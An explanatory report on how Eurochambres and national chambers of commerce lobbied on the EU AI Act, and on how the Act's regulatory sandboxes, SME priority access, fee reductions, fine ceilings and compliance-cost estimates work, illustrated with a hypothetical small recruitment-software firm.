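# Eurochambres on AI regulatory sandboxes and small-business support in the EU AI Act

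## Who Eurochambres is and what it asked for

Eurochambres is the association of European chambers of commerce and industry. Based in Brussels, it represents businesses of every trade and size to the EU institutions. In its position on Better Regulation, the EU's rules for how it makes laws, Eurochambres (2026) said it represents more than 20 million businesses and 1,700 regional and local chambers. Over 93% of those businesses are SMEs (micro, small and medium-sized enterprises), which the EU defines as having fewer than 250 staff and either a turnover of at most €50 million or a balance sheet of at most €43 million. Firms belong to chambers, whose national associations belong to Eurochambres. In 2023 it had 43 such associations and two transnational chamber organisations, according to its *European Commission's proposal for an Artificial Intelligence Liability Directive (AILD)* (2023).

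Legal and testing costs under the EU's AI Act, the 2024 law on artificial intelligence, weigh more heavily on small firms than on large ones. The Act eases some of this burden by giving small firms priority access to supervised test schemes called sandboxes, lower fees for official checks, and guidance from national authorities. Chambers of commerce argued for some of these measures, and for much else.

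Chambers represent large companies as well as small ones, so they are not strictly small-business lobbies. DIHK's *Zu dem Vorschlag der EU-Kommission für ein Europäisches Gesetz über Künstliche Intelligenz* (2021), the German national association's opinion on the first draft of the AI Act, closes by describing the membership as several million firms that belong by law, from kiosk owners to the corporations in the DAX share index. Measures that a chamber requests on behalf of SMEs often help its large members too.

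Eurochambres lobbies mostly in writing, through position papers on draft laws and the law-making process and letters to senior officials and ministers. In July 2025 it wrote to the Commission's Secretary-General to ask that new laws be prepared at a more realistic pace. It objects in particular to consultations that run over the summer and New Year holidays, when small firms have nobody free to answer. Its president, Vladimír Dlouhý, wrote to the Cypriot industry minister on 20 May 2026, just before EU ministers met on competitiveness, as Agence Europe reported in *Eurochambres warns European preferences and low-carbon requirements will generate additional costs*. Eurochambres also signs joint statements with other associations, including one that is its most direct intervention on the AI Act.

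### The AI Act and its sandboxes

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sorts AI systems by risk. It bans a few uses and places its main obligations on high-risk systems, such as recruitment software or the safety parts of regulated products. Most other systems have light obligations or none. The heaviest obligations fall on the provider, the firm that develops a system (or has it developed) and puts it on the market under its own name. The deployer, the firm that uses the system in its work, has fewer obligations.

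Before a high-risk system goes on sale, it must pass a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the Act's requirements. In many cases the provider may do this itself, as Commission Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen said in her answer to a *Parliamentary question*. In others the provider must pay a notified body, an independent organisation authorised to do it.

Lawmakers amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of 8 July 2026, before most of the high-risk rules had taken effect. According to a statement by the retail association EuroCommerce, carried by EUbusiness, the agreement behind the amendment moved the start of those rules to December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

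Under the AI Act, a sandbox is a scheme run by a public authority in which a firm develops and tests an AI system for a limited time, under supervision and according to an agreed plan. The European Commission explained in *Regulatory Sandboxes*, its call for comments on the detailed rules, that the tests can take place in real-world conditions where appropriate. Sandboxes appeal to small firms because they give them access to the regulator, so they can find out whether a product complies while it is still cheap to change.

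### The first demands, 2021

Eurochambres asked for legal certainty and for gentler treatment of small firms across all EU law. Its 2023 and 2026 positions and the joint statement it signed in March 2026 contain no request for AI sandboxes, priority access or lower fees, and no submission of its own on the 2021 proposal has been found. Its member chambers made the specific requests on sandboxes and on guidance under the AI Act.

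The Commission published its proposal on 21 April 2021, and DIHK replied on 5 August. It worried that regulation would widen the existing gap in AI use between large and small firms. In its survey, about a third of firms with more than 1,000 staff used AI, compared with roughly one in ten firms with fewer than ten. It wanted the Commission to produce guidance documents to help small firms identify their risk class and set up the compliance, risk and quality management the law would require.

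DIHK said firms should be able to enter sandboxes easily and with as little bureaucracy as possible. It also said sandboxes should cover related areas of law, since an AI product rarely raises questions under only one statute. The tests should include how people interact with the system.

Many small firms buy AI from a supplier and cannot inspect the data behind it, so DIHK also asked that they be able to rely on the supplier's declaration or label that the data met the Act's requirements. It also asked that firms not need a new conformity assessment each time they improve an existing product. DIHK offered the 79 German chambers as advisers to SMEs, so its request for guidance was partly an attempt to secure a role for the chambers.

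However, DIHK was commenting on a sandbox that the Commission had already designed. Article 55 of the Commission's draft also gave small providers priority access to sandboxes, provided for a channel through which authorities would answer their questions, and required conformity assessment fees to be scaled down for smaller firms in line with their size. All four measures were therefore in the draft before any lobby replied to it. Business groups may have pressed for them in earlier consultations, but that would need separate evidence.

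Small Business Standards, which represents SMEs in the writing of technical standards, also sent comments in the same month. Its *SBS reply to the Artificial Intelligence Act consultation* (2021) broadly welcomed harmonised rules.

### The negotiations of 2023

Eurochambres addressed AI in its 2 March 2023 paper on the proposed AI Liability Directive, which was separate from the AI Act. The directive would have made it easier to win compensation for harm caused by an AI system. It would have let courts order a company to disclose evidence about a high-risk system and, in some circumstances, presume that the company's fault had led to the harmful output. The Commission has since withdrawn the proposal.

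Eurochambres objected mainly to vagueness. It asked how a firm would know when a claim was "plausible" or evidence "relevant", and argued that businesses should be able to judge a law's effects from the start, without waiting years for the courts to settle its meaning. It wanted a fixed period before a disclosure request counted as refused, tighter limits on who could make one, and stronger protection for trade secrets. It was sceptical about presuming fault-based causation for systems that were not high-risk. It did welcome the fact that a business harmed by someone else's AI could have used the same rules as a claimant.

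The paper bears on the AI Act because the directive took its key terms from the Act. The definitions of high-risk and provider were still under negotiation, so Eurochambres called its assessment provisional. It urged legislators to take the "utmost care" not to burden SMEs and start-ups disproportionately, but proposed no specific measure to prevent this, such as a sandbox or a fee rule.

DIHK was again more specific. On 21 July 2023, during the three-way talks in which Parliament, Council and Commission settle an EU law's final text, it published *Zu den Trilogverhandlungen zum Entwurf eines Gesetzes über Künstliche Intelligenz (AI-Act)* (2023). It repeated its 2021 passage on sandboxes almost word for word and added one point, that firms should be able to test physically, virtually or in a mix of the two, as Parliament had proposed.

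DIHK's new concern was that the AI Act would cause bottlenecks like those medical device makers had faced at the notified bodies that certify their products. Parliament had proposed letting providers contest a high-risk label and get an answer within three months. DIHK wanted no reply by that deadline to count as approval, though it added that this should not become the normal route.

DIHK also observed that many of its 2021 demands had reappeared in Parliament's draft, which shows agreement but doesn't establish influence. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, an association of small technology firms, was lobbying the same members of Parliament. Its *AI Act Open Letter Supporting AI Innovators*, signed by 60 companies and business associations, proposed ways to make the Act friendlier to SMEs. When several groups want similar things from the same legislators, crediting a clause to one of them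 requires further evidence, such as an amendment that copies that group's wording or a negotiator's account of where the clause came from.

### Requests about putting the Act into practice, 2025

After the Act became law, the chambers' requests became more practical. The Austrian chamber, WKO, made the fullest list of requests in *Stellungnahme zur öffentlichen Konsultation der Europäischen Kommission zur Strategie „KI anwenden“* (2025), its reply to a Commission consultation on spreading the use of AI. It asked for an AI support desk in each national authority that firms could easily contact when a rule was unclear. It also asked for simplified compliance paths for SMEs, based on how risky their application is, and a step-by-step roadmap for all firms, tailored to their risk level and industry.

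WKO went further than DIHK on sandboxes. It wanted authorities to use them to give firms practical help with the Act's requirements, and it called for European and cross-border sandboxes on top of the national ones. It also considered the Commission's AI Office, which supervises the largest AI models, badly understaffed, because only 30 of its 140 planned staff were to oversee the Act's implementation.

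The Munich chamber, a regional body under DIHK, made a similar point about borders before the Commission proposed the omnibus in November 2025. Its paper *Vorschläge für eine Verschlankung und Vereinfachung der KI-Verordnung* called for several EU countries to build sandboxes together, so that standards and use would fit a single market. The concern is sensible for a small exporter, who gains little from one authority's view if the authority in a neighbouring country takes another.

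IHK München also wanted the EU to examine rules graded by company size. Some of its ideas went well beyond help for SMEs, such as considering whether to drop the Act's specific rules for high-risk systems and rely on liability law instead, and whether to suspend the Act or at least its fines. Dropping the high-risk rules would weaken the case for sandboxes, because firms without those obligations would have much less use for them.

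The chambers had by now become more selective about guidance. The Munich chamber complained that the first official guides were so long they added to the paperwork, and it wanted binding answers that firms could rely on. In its opinion of 14 October on the planned simplification package, DIHK (2025) used nearly the same sentences as the Munich chamber about small firms' lack of legal expertise and the practical skills the EU's help desk should build up. The shared wording gives some indication of how positions spread through the chamber network, but it does not show who wrote the sentences first.

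To help SMEs, DIHK asked for a catalogue of typical SME applications with a clear risk rating for each, self-assessment tools, and safe-harbour rules, under which a firm that follows set steps counts as compliant. It also wanted the official guidelines on high-risk systems to come out before their deadline of 2 February 2026, with examples from many sectors. In its view, firms should be able to obey the law without paying for expensive outside advice.

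Eurochambres itself made more general requests in a position paper on the single market dated 20 October 2025. It called for better use of "Think Small First", the principle that legislators should design laws around small firms from the outset rather than correct them afterwards. It also proposed that every new EU law include a table of the obligations it creates, Marchal reported in *Eurochambres calls for ambitious ‘roadmap’ for single market*.

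### The omnibus, 2026

The Better Regulation position of 10 February 2026 developed both ideas, calling for the table of obligations to be legally binding and for the Commission to test every new proposal for its effect on SMEs. Eurochambres also wanted new laws to routinely include provisions such as longer transition periods for smaller businesses and the principle of "guiding before sanctioning". It said SMEs should have to comply only once the Commission or national authorities had the necessary IT systems and infrastructure in place.

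This is the closest Eurochambres came to asking for guidance from national authorities, and it was discussing EU legislation in general, not the AI Act. It was also wary of guidance as a substitute for clear law, and complained that FAQs and non-binding guidelines pile up around vague statutes without giving firms legal certainty. The Munich chamber asked for binding answers out of a similar concern.

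A month later Eurochambres addressed the AI Act directly by signing the *Joint industry statement on the AI omnibus* (2026) of 12 March from DIGITALEUROPE, which represents the digital industry. The Slovenian and Croatian chambers also signed, as did more than forty other organisations, including the European carmakers' and medical technology associations.

The signatories had two main requests. First, they wanted the Commission to make a separate, short proposal to postpone the Act's deadlines, as it had for the EU's sustainability reporting rules, where Parliament approved a postponement within weeks in spring 2025. Second, they wanted to change Annex I of the Act, which lists existing product safety laws in two sections. Makers of products in Section A, such as machinery and medical devices, must meet the Act's high-risk requirements as well as their own safety rules. The signatories wanted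 those sectors moved to Section B, so that each sector's own legislation and authorities would deal with AI.

The statement mentions SMEs mainly in an estimate of compliance costs, which it puts at up to €319,000 initially for a single high-risk system. The remedies were not specific to SMEs. A later deadline and a move to Section B help a large machine builder as much as a small one, and probably more, since it has more products in scope. The signatories asked for nothing on sandboxes, fees or priority access. Although its members are mostly small firms, Eurochambres used the negotiation on the AI Act to back relief from obligations rather than support in meeting them.

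The Spanish chamber, Cámara de Comercio de España, set similar priorities in *Consulta pública de la Comisión Europea relativa a Simplificación* (2026), its report of the same month. It backed longer deadlines, with a grace period of at least 12 months for high-risk systems, and wanted to remove any mechanism for bringing the date forward again. It made no request on sandboxes. To address the problem of 27 sets of authorities, it proposed that the first national decision on a type of system create a presumption of validity in the other member states, which any of them could rebut if it had doubts. It also proposed that a firm's existing data protection assessment should count, where sufficient, as the fundamental rights assessment under the AI Act.

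Priority access and lower fees are absent from the Spanish report, the Munich paper, and DIHK's opinions of 2021 and 2023. One plausible reason is that the Commission's first draft already included both, which left the chambers little to ask for. In March 2026, the German AI association KIBV, which is outside the chamber network, commented on the Commission's plan for an EU-level sandbox. It welcomed the priority for SMEs and start-ups but warned that the scheme's value would depend entirely on how accessible it was and what firms gained from taking part (KIBV, 2026).

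## How a sandbox works in law, and who gets in first

Articles 57 to 60 of the AI Act cover sandboxes and testing, and Article 62 gives SMEs priority access. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter VI* shows the 2024 and July 2026 wording of the sandbox rules side by side. The Act left the detailed procedure to the Commission, which adopted it on 10 November 2026 as Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/2487. Europalov's *Kommisjonens gjennomføringsforordning (EU) 2026/2487* (2026), an entry in a Norwegian database of EU law, reproduces the regulation's recitals, the opening paragraphs that explain its rules. The European Commission's draft *Commission Implementing Regulation* (2025), published for comment in December 2025, sets out the procedure article by article. The final recitals differ from the draft in several places, so a firm should check the draft's details against the adopted articles.

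Take a firm of 40 people that is developing software to rank job applicants, which counts as a high-risk system.

### Applying for a place

Any provider or prospective provider may apply to join a sandbox, but a deployer can take part only as a partner in a provider's application. DIHK pointed out in 2021 that many small firms buy their AI from a supplier. These firms can join only if a provider applies with them.

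Under the draft, a project was eligible if its system was not yet on the market, or if the provider was going to modify it substantially. The authority then had to weigh at least five things:

- whether the firm needed a sandbox because of a specific regulatory or practical difficulty
- how much the authority and the sector could learn from the project
- how far it served the public interest and EU policy
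- how mature and economically viable the proposal was
- how innovative the system was

The final recitals describe similar criteria. Under them, a system can count as innovative if it applies existing technology in a new field or includes a new way of complying with the law. They also let authorities consider their own capacity and add other criteria that are reasonable and justified.

These criteria favour projects that raise unusual legal questions. If the recruitment firm mainly needs help with its technical documentation, it may lose out to a project from which the authority would learn more. DIHK had asked for easy entry with little bureaucracy. The Act requires simple procedures, but applicants still have to compete for places.

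The authority must decide within three months of the application, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 58*. A rejected firm can appeal under national procedures. The final recitals say that the firm should have a right to be heard and to see its file, and that the authority must give reasons.

### What priority means

Article 62 requires member states to give SMEs, including start-ups, priority access to sandboxes if they have a registered office or a branch in the EU. Other SMEs may apply without priority. The office or branch can be in any member state, so under the article's wording a Slovenian SME keeps its priority when it applies to an Austrian sandbox.

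The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act to define SMEs by the Commission's 2003 recommendation. That recommendation counts the staff and turnover of linked companies, so a 40-person subsidiary of a large group would normally not qualify. Start-ups have no separate status, so one that has grown past the SME ceilings loses its priority.

Priority applies only to SMEs that meet the eligibility conditions and selection criteria, so a small firm with a weak project can't get in ahead of a large firm with a good one just because it is small. The Act doesn't define what priority means in practice. An authority might reserve places for SMEs, read their applications first, or prefer an SME only when two projects are equally good. The recruitment firm's chances of getting in would depend heavily on which of these the authority chose.

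Even a strong SME may not get a place. Most companies in the EU are SMEs, so the firm's main rivals may well have the same priority. The final recitals also allow authorities to focus on particular sectors for a time, especially in a sandbox's early phase. If the authority has chosen health and energy that year, a recruitment product may have to wait. Under Article 58, sandboxes should keep up with demand, but no individual firm has a right to a place.

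### What it costs

Participation is free for SMEs, except for "exceptional costs", which authorities may recover in a fair and proportionate way. The draft defined these as costs beyond what the authority could reasonably expect from the agreed plan. It also required an itemised invoice and a warning before participation starts, and the final recitals keep both. Neither the Act nor the draft sets a ceiling, so a firm should ask for an estimate before it signs.

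Larger companies may have to pay a fee to take part in a sandbox. The draft allowed a fee proportionate to the authority's costs, and the final recitals allow one equal to the actual costs. The recitals also give public bodies the same terms as SMEs.

Even with free entry, the firm still pays for staff time, legal advice and computing. For a company of 40 people, months of work by two or three engineers could easily cost more than any fee the authority might have charged.

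### Inside the sandbox

Once a firm has a place, it agrees a sandbox plan with the authority. Under the draft, the plan had to include a timeline with an end date, the objectives, the legal requirements the project would examine, and whether the project would use personal data. Where the risks made them necessary, the plan also had to include safeguards and a procedure for reporting serious incidents. Both sides could change the plan later by agreement.

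The firm then develops, trains and tests its system under supervision. The authority must explain what the Act requires and how to comply, and help to identify risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. For example, the recruitment firm could find out whether its test data represent older applicants well enough while it still has time to collect more. The Act sets no maximum stay, but the length must suit the project's complexity and scale, and the authority may extend it. The authority can also suspend the project if testing reveals a serious risk that nobody can effectively reduce.

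Article 59 lets sandbox participants reuse personal data lawfully collected for another purpose, but only to develop AI systems that serve a substantial public interest in public safety and health, the environment, energy, transport and critical infrastructure, or public administration. Participants must show that anonymised or synthetic data would not be enough. They must also keep the personal data in a separate, protected environment and delete them when the project ends.

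Commercial recruitment is not on the list, so the firm would need another legal basis for reusing old job applications. The 2026 amendment does help the firm in one respect, because a new Article 4a lets providers process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, where strictly necessary to find and correct bias in a high-risk system. This applies inside and outside a sandbox.

The firm may also want to test its software on real applicants. In a sandbox, it agrees on the safeguards with the authority. Since the amendment, the testing plan has been part of the sandbox plan, so the firm doesn't need a separate procedure.

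Article 60 also allows such tests outside a sandbox. The firm submits a plan to the market surveillance authority, the body that polices products on sale. If the authority does not reply within 30 days, the plan counts as approved, unless national law rules out approval by silence. Tests may last up to six months and be extended once by up to six more. The people involved must normally give informed consent, and the firm must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. A small firm that only wants to run a test may therefore find Article 60 quicker than competing for a sandbox place, although it gets less guidance and no protection from fines.

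### What the firm gains, and what it doesn't

At the end, the authority writes an exit report on the firm's activities and their results. The draft gave the authority two months to deliver this report. On request, the firm also gets written proof of the activities it completed successfully. The firm may use both documents as evidence of compliance in its conformity assessment.

Publishing the full report requires the firm's consent, but the draft allowed authorities to publish key findings without it. The draft also presumed that authorities could disclose any information not marked confidential in the plan. A firm with trade secrets should therefore identify them when it negotiates the plan.

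Neither document is an approval. Under the final recitals, leaving a sandbox gives no presumption of conformity, meaning nobody has to assume the product meets the Act's requirements. Notified bodies and market surveillance authorities should take the documents "positively" into account and speed up the assessment to a reasonable extent.

How much this helps depends on the product. Among the stand-alone high-risk systems, only biometric ones currently involve a notified body. The recruitment firm will assess its own software, so there is no outside assessment to speed up. Its exit report will mainly be useful later, if an authority or a cautious customer asks how the firm reached its conclusions.

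The clearest legal benefit is protection from fines under Article 57(12), which the law firm activeMind.legal reproduces in full. Authorities may not impose administrative fines for breaches of the AI Act if the participant keeps to the plan and terms of participation and follows their guidance in good faith. The protection covers breaches of other laws only if the authorities responsible for those laws actively supervised the system and gave guidance on compliance. The recruitment firm would therefore want the data protection authority involved from the start.

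The protection from fines matters mostly once a firm tests its product on real applicants. While the firm is still working on its own servers, it has few obligations under the Act to breach, because the Act already exempts most research and testing before a product goes on the market, apart from real-world testing. The sentence on fines also refers only to "prospective providers", while the sentence before it, on liability, covers providers as well. A firm that brings a product already on sale into the sandbox should ask the authority whether the protection applies to it.

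Participants remain liable for any damage they cause to third parties. If the software wrongly rejects applicants during a live test, those who suffer a loss can claim compensation under ordinary EU and national law.

The sandbox also gives firms no exemption from the Act's requirements, only help with them. Some other sandboxes are less strict. On 4 December 2026 the Council announced a non-binding recommendation that sets common principles for sandboxes of every kind. Under these principles, firms may receive temporary exemptions from specific legal requirements, as The Brussels Times reported in *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026). In *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, Divissenko (2026) described the Commission's proposal for the recommendation as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up.

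### From the 2021 proposal to the 2026 amendment

The Commission's 2021 proposal already gave small firms priority access to sandboxes, but it did not require member states to set one up, so a small firm could have had priority in a country that had no sandbox. The 2024 Act made sandboxes compulsory and added free participation and the protection from fines.

| | 2021 proposal | 2024 Act | After the 2026 amendment |
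|---|---|---|---|
| National sandbox | Optional | At least one per member state, alone or shared | Unchanged |
| Deadline | None | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| Priority in national sandboxes | Micro and small firms, and start-ups | All SMEs with an office or branch in the EU | Unchanged |
| Cost to SMEs | No rule | Free, except for exceptional costs | Unchanged |
| Protection from fines | None | For firms that follow the plan and guidance in good faith | Unchanged |
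| AI Office sandbox | None | None | Optional, with priority for SMEs and SMCs |

The postponement of sandboxes need not hurt small firms, because lawmakers delayed the high-risk rules as well. Under the 2024 timetable, sandboxes and the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems were both due on 2 August 2026, which left no time to use a sandbox before the rules began. The new dates are four months apart, which is still tight. If the recruitment firm applies on 2 August 2027 and the authority takes its full three months, the firm will get its answer in early November, about a month before the rules start on 2 December. It would then have to delay its launch or go ahead without the authority's advice. Makers of AI built into regulated products have a full year between the two dates, as they did before.

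The amendment moved machinery to Section B of Annex I, as the joint statement that Eurochambres signed had requested. But the sandbox articles apply to high-risk systems in Section B products only once the sector's own law incorporates the Act's high-risk requirements. The Commission has until 2 August 2028 to do this for machinery. On a plain reading, a small firm building an AI safety component for a machine can't rely on the Act's sandbox provisions until it does. Its member state may allow real-world testing in the meantime, under a new Article 60a.

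### The AI Office's sandbox and the mid-caps

The amendment allows but doesn't require the Commission's AI Office to set up a sandbox at EU level. This sandbox would give priority to SMEs and small mid-caps (SMCs). An SMC is a firm that has outgrown the SME definition but has fewer than 750 staff and either a turnover of at most €150 million or a balance sheet of at most €129 million. The amendment's stated reason for helping SMCs is that they face administrative burdens similar to those of SMEs.

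In this one sandbox, SMCs do weaken the SMEs' priority. The text does not rank a firm of 40 people above one of 700, and the larger firm can probably afford to prepare a better application.

The practical effect is likely to be small, because few SMEs could use the sandbox anyway. It covers only systems that the AI Office supervises. The main group is systems built on a general-purpose model, such as the kind behind a chatbot, by the same company or group that developed the model. The other is systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine. If the recruitment firm builds its product on another company's model, it has to apply to a national sandbox.

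SMEs keep their priority in national sandboxes. The amendment did not change Article 62, and the final recitals give SMCs priority only in the AI Office's sandbox. SMCs did not gain free participation either. Lawmakers added SMCs to the Act's general aim of speeding up market access through sandboxes. An authority might cite that aim when choosing between applicants, but it gives SMCs no right to priority.

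An earlier change probably lengthened the priority queue more than adding SMCs did. The 2021 proposal gave priority only to start-ups and to micro and small firms, which have fewer than 50 staff. The 2024 Act extended it to medium-sized firms with up to 249 staff, so the recruitment firm had already lost some of its advantage two years before SMCs were added.

### Objections to the design

The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (April 2026), which draws on Novelli, Hacker and colleagues' *Getting Regulatory Sandboxes Right*, warned that national authorities could have very unequal resources. The Act requires member states to give their authorities enough resources and allows countries to share a sandbox. The Commission may provide technical support. But the Act sets no minimum budget or number of places, so a government can formally comply by running a sandbox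 that admits very few firms.

A second objection is that providers might choose the least strict sandbox. Mutual recognition could make this worse, because Article 58 requires that participation in any member state's sandbox carry the same legal effects across the EU. This is useful for a small exporter, but it also means that time in a lenient sandbox formally counts as much as time in a demanding one.

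The implementing regulation tries to deal with this through common selection criteria and templates. Under the draft, authorities were only to take the templates into account, but under the final recitals they should apply them and adjust them only where strictly necessary. A lenient sandbox also does less damage because passing through it creates no presumption of conformity, so a notified body can still find fault with the product. But common templates will not make officials equally strict, and the regulation leaves supervision to each authority.

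The Research Service also criticised the timing. When it wrote, member states had four months left to open their sandboxes and the Commission had not yet adopted the common rules. The postponement and the November regulation have eased that problem by giving authorities almost nine months to work with the final text.

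## Fees, paperwork, fines and guidance

The AI Act also has support measures for firms that never enter a sandbox, covering the price of official checks, paperwork, the size of fines and access to advice. The EU's July 2026 amendment changed most of these measures and extended several to SMCs.

| Measure | 2024 rule | 2026 change | Duty or permission | SMCs covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity assessment fees, Article 62 | Fees must fall in proportion to an SME's size | None | Duty on whoever sets the fees | No |
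| Technical documentation, Article 11 | SMEs may use a simplified form, designed for micro and small firms | Form must suit all SMEs and SMCs | Duty on the Commission to issue the form and on notified bodies to accept it | Yes |
| Quality management, Article 63 | Independent microenterprises may simplify some elements | All independent SMEs may do so | Duty on the Commission to write guidelines | No |
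| Fine ceiling, Article 99 | SMEs face the lower of two ceilings | SMCs do too, for most breaches | Binding limit on authorities | Yes, except for banned practices |
| Training and advice channels, Article 62 | Member states must provide them | None | Duty on member states | No |
| National guidance, Article 70 | Authorities may advise firms, especially SMEs | Adds SMCs | Permission only | Yes |
| AI literacy, Article 4 | Firms must do their best to ensure that staff know enough about AI | Firms must support staff in learning; the Commission and member states must help | Duty on firms and on public bodies | The softer duty covers all firms, but the help is aimed at SMEs |

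Only Article 70 leaves help entirely to an authority's discretion. But several of the duties are loosely worded, so a small firm may find it hard to show that anyone has breached them.

### Fees

Article 62 ties the fee reduction to a firm's size, the size of its market and other relevant indicators, but it sets no scale, so two notified bodies could offer the same firm very different reductions and both claim to comply.

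The reduction also saves nothing for a firm that doesn't need a notified body. Suppose the 40-person recruitment software firm has a turnover of €6 million. Recital 43 of the 2026 amendment confirms that its software needs no outside assessor, so the firm has no assessment fee to reduce.

A 40-person firm that makes diagnostic software for hospitals is in a different position, because medical device law generally requires a notified body to assess such software. Under the amended Article 43, the same assessment must cover the AI Act's requirements. *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021) estimated that certifying one AI product would cost €16,800 to €23,000. A medical technology company interviewed for *European AI Standards* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025) expected to pay more than €200,000. If a notified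 body cut its price by, for illustration, a quarter, the firm would save about €5,000 on a €20,000 bill and €50,000 on a €200,000 one. It is unclear how much of a combined bill the reduction would cover, since Article 62 applies to assessments under the AI Act and much of the work would concern medical device law.

A lower fee doesn't help if no notified body has time for the work. Renda and colleagues reported that qualified bodies were in "extremely short supply" and seldom examined software. They expected high demand and weak competition to raise prices in the early years.

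The amendment is meant to ease the shortage. Bodies already approved under product safety laws may assess the AI in those products if they meet certain conditions, and they have until 28 January 2028 to apply for designation under the AI Act. Manufacturers may still assess their own products where the sector's law allows it, provided they have applied harmonised standards (official technical standards that carry a presumption of compliance) or the Commission's own specifications covering all the high-risk requirements. A small manufacturer that can use this route avoids the whole fee.

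### Paperwork

The technical documentation for a high-risk system describes how the system works and how the provider built and tested it. A firm that opts for the simplified version must use the Commission's form. The Act sets no deadline for the Commission to produce this form.

The saving is probably modest. Renda and colleagues estimate that documents and record-keeping cost €4,390 per product, so even a form that halved the work would save only about €2,200.

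Quality management costs far more. A provider of a high-risk system needs written procedures and clear responsibilities for everything from design and testing to serious incidents. According to the same study, setting up a quality management system from scratch would cost €193,000 to €330,000, and maintaining it would cost another €71,400 a year.

The extension of Article 63 may therefore be the most valuable change for the recruitment firm. The 2024 rule limited the simplification to microenterprises, which have fewer than ten staff, so the firm was too large. It now qualifies, provided it has no partner or linked enterprises. Under the EU's SME definition, a company that owns 25% or more of the firm generally counts as a partner, with exceptions for venture capital funds, universities and some other investors. If an industrial group bought a 30% stake, the firm could lose the simplification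 while still counting as an SME.

Article 63 simplifies only "certain elements" of the quality management system, which the Commission must identify in guidelines. The guidelines have no deadline, and a firm can't budget for the saving until it knows which elements they cover. The other requirements for high-risk AI systems still apply, including those on risk management, data and human oversight.

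SMCs have to rely on Article 17, which requires quality management to be proportionate to the provider's size. The amendment names SMEs and SMCs in that article, but every provider must still be as rigorous as compliance requires.

A small firm that builds on another company's AI also needs information from its supplier. Article 25 requires the two to agree in writing on what information and technical access the supplier will provide. The amendment made breaches of this duty punishable by a fine, which should help a small customer get this information from a large supplier.

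### Fines

The maximum fine for breaching the high-risk duties is generally €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For an SME, it is whichever is lower. The recruitment firm, with a turnover of €6 million, could therefore be fined at most €180,000 for such a breach. Under the general rule, the maximum would be €15 million, two and a half times its turnover.

The amendment did not change the SME rule but added a similar one for SMCs in Article 99(6a). An SMC with a turnover of €100 million now faces a maximum fine of €3 million instead of €15 million. The new rule does not cover banned AI practices, for which an SMC can still be fined up to €35 million or 7% of turnover, whichever is higher. For SMEs, the lower of the two amounts is the maximum even for banned practices, which is €420,000 for the recruitment firm.

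These are maximum amounts, and most fines should be smaller. When they impose penalties, member states must consider the interests and economic viability of SMEs and, since the amendment, of SMCs. They may also provide for warnings and other non-monetary measures.

The recruitment firm's maximum fine of €180,000 is lower than the €193,000 at the bottom of the estimate for a new quality management system. Risking the fine could still be more expensive, because the authorities can also order a product off the market, which could put a firm that depends on one product out of business.

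### Guidance and training

Article 62 requires member states to organise training on the Act for SMEs. They must also use existing channels to advise firms and answer their questions, and set up new ones where appropriate. The article sets no standard for how quickly or thoroughly the authorities must reply. The European Commission's *AI Act* page directs firms to an information platform and the AI Act Service Desk.

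Together with Article 70, this requires that small firms have somewhere to ask for advice, but no article makes the advice binding, which is why the Munich chamber wanted it to be. A firm that follows official advice outside a sandbox lacks the protection from fines that sandbox participants have, although an authority would find it awkward to punish a firm for following advice the authority gave.

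The amendment sets deadlines for some written guidance. By 1 August 2027 the Commission must explain how makers of regulated products can combine the AI Act's requirements with those of their own sector. By 2 September 2027 it must publish guidance and a template for the plan that providers use to monitor a high-risk system after sale. The recruitment firm would get the template three months before its duties begin.

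The AI literacy duty in Article 4 affects many more firms because it applies to every provider and deployer, including a shop that uses a chatbot to answer customers. Under the amendment, firms must still take measures to support their staff's knowledge of AI, but they don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. The Commission must publish practical examples of how to comply. Some countries already offered training. Ireland had a free online course for SMEs, according to *AI Act* (2025), the Irish Department of Enterprise's assessment of how the law affects small firms.

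Most small firms use AI but don't develop high-risk systems, so the change to Article 4 probably affects more of them than any other measure here, though it saves each of them very little.

### What compliance costs

In the joint statement of March 2026, DIGITALEUROPE and the other signatories said a high-risk system could cost an SME €319,000 initially, plus up to €150,000 a year. With certification and staff included, they put the initial cost at €600,000 and said this would reduce an SME's profits by 30–40%. They did not describe the SME they had in mind, but those percentages imply annual profits of €1.5 million to €2 million. A firm with a turnover of €6 million is unlikely to make that much profit.

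#### The €319,000 and the €150,000

A footnote attributes the €319,000 to the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document Impact Assessment* (2021), but this attribution is doubtful. ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021) reports that Commission staff said the assessment left out the cost of a quality management system, because most companies making AI systems already had one and including it would be "misleading". A figure of €319,000 is hard to reach without that cost. It is closer to the estimates in the supporting study by Renda and colleagues, where it would be near the top of the range for setting up a quality management system.

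The footnote gives no source for the €150,000 a year. The study's own annual figures are €71,400 to maintain the quality system and €29,277 to meet five requirements for one product, a total of about €101,000.

These estimates depend heavily on their assumptions. Renda and colleagues assumed an average AI product that cost €170,000 to develop and used a cost model from Germany's statistical office to estimate how long each compliance task would take. They worked from the Commission's 2020 plans, before the law existed. They expected the cost of meeting the five requirements to be about 36% lower by 2025, because firms would do some of the work anyway and would learn with practice. A firm with several AI products could also spread the cost of one quality system across them.

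The study's cost estimate may also be too low because it leaves out outside lawyers and consultants. The researchers found that legal experts charge €250 to €1,600 an hour, and a small firm without an in-house lawyer would probably need a lot of this advice.

The same figures caused a dispute in 2021. Benjamin Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, claimed that an SME with a high-risk system could face costs of up to €400,000. CEPS, the research institute that had led the study, replied in *Clarifying the costs for the EU’s AI Act* (2021) that he had probably added the top set-up cost to a year's maintenance. It said a firm would pay the full amount only if it had no quality management system. Tech Monitor quoted a rebuttal that called this a "truly exceptional case", since most of the companies concerned already came under product safety law and had such systems.

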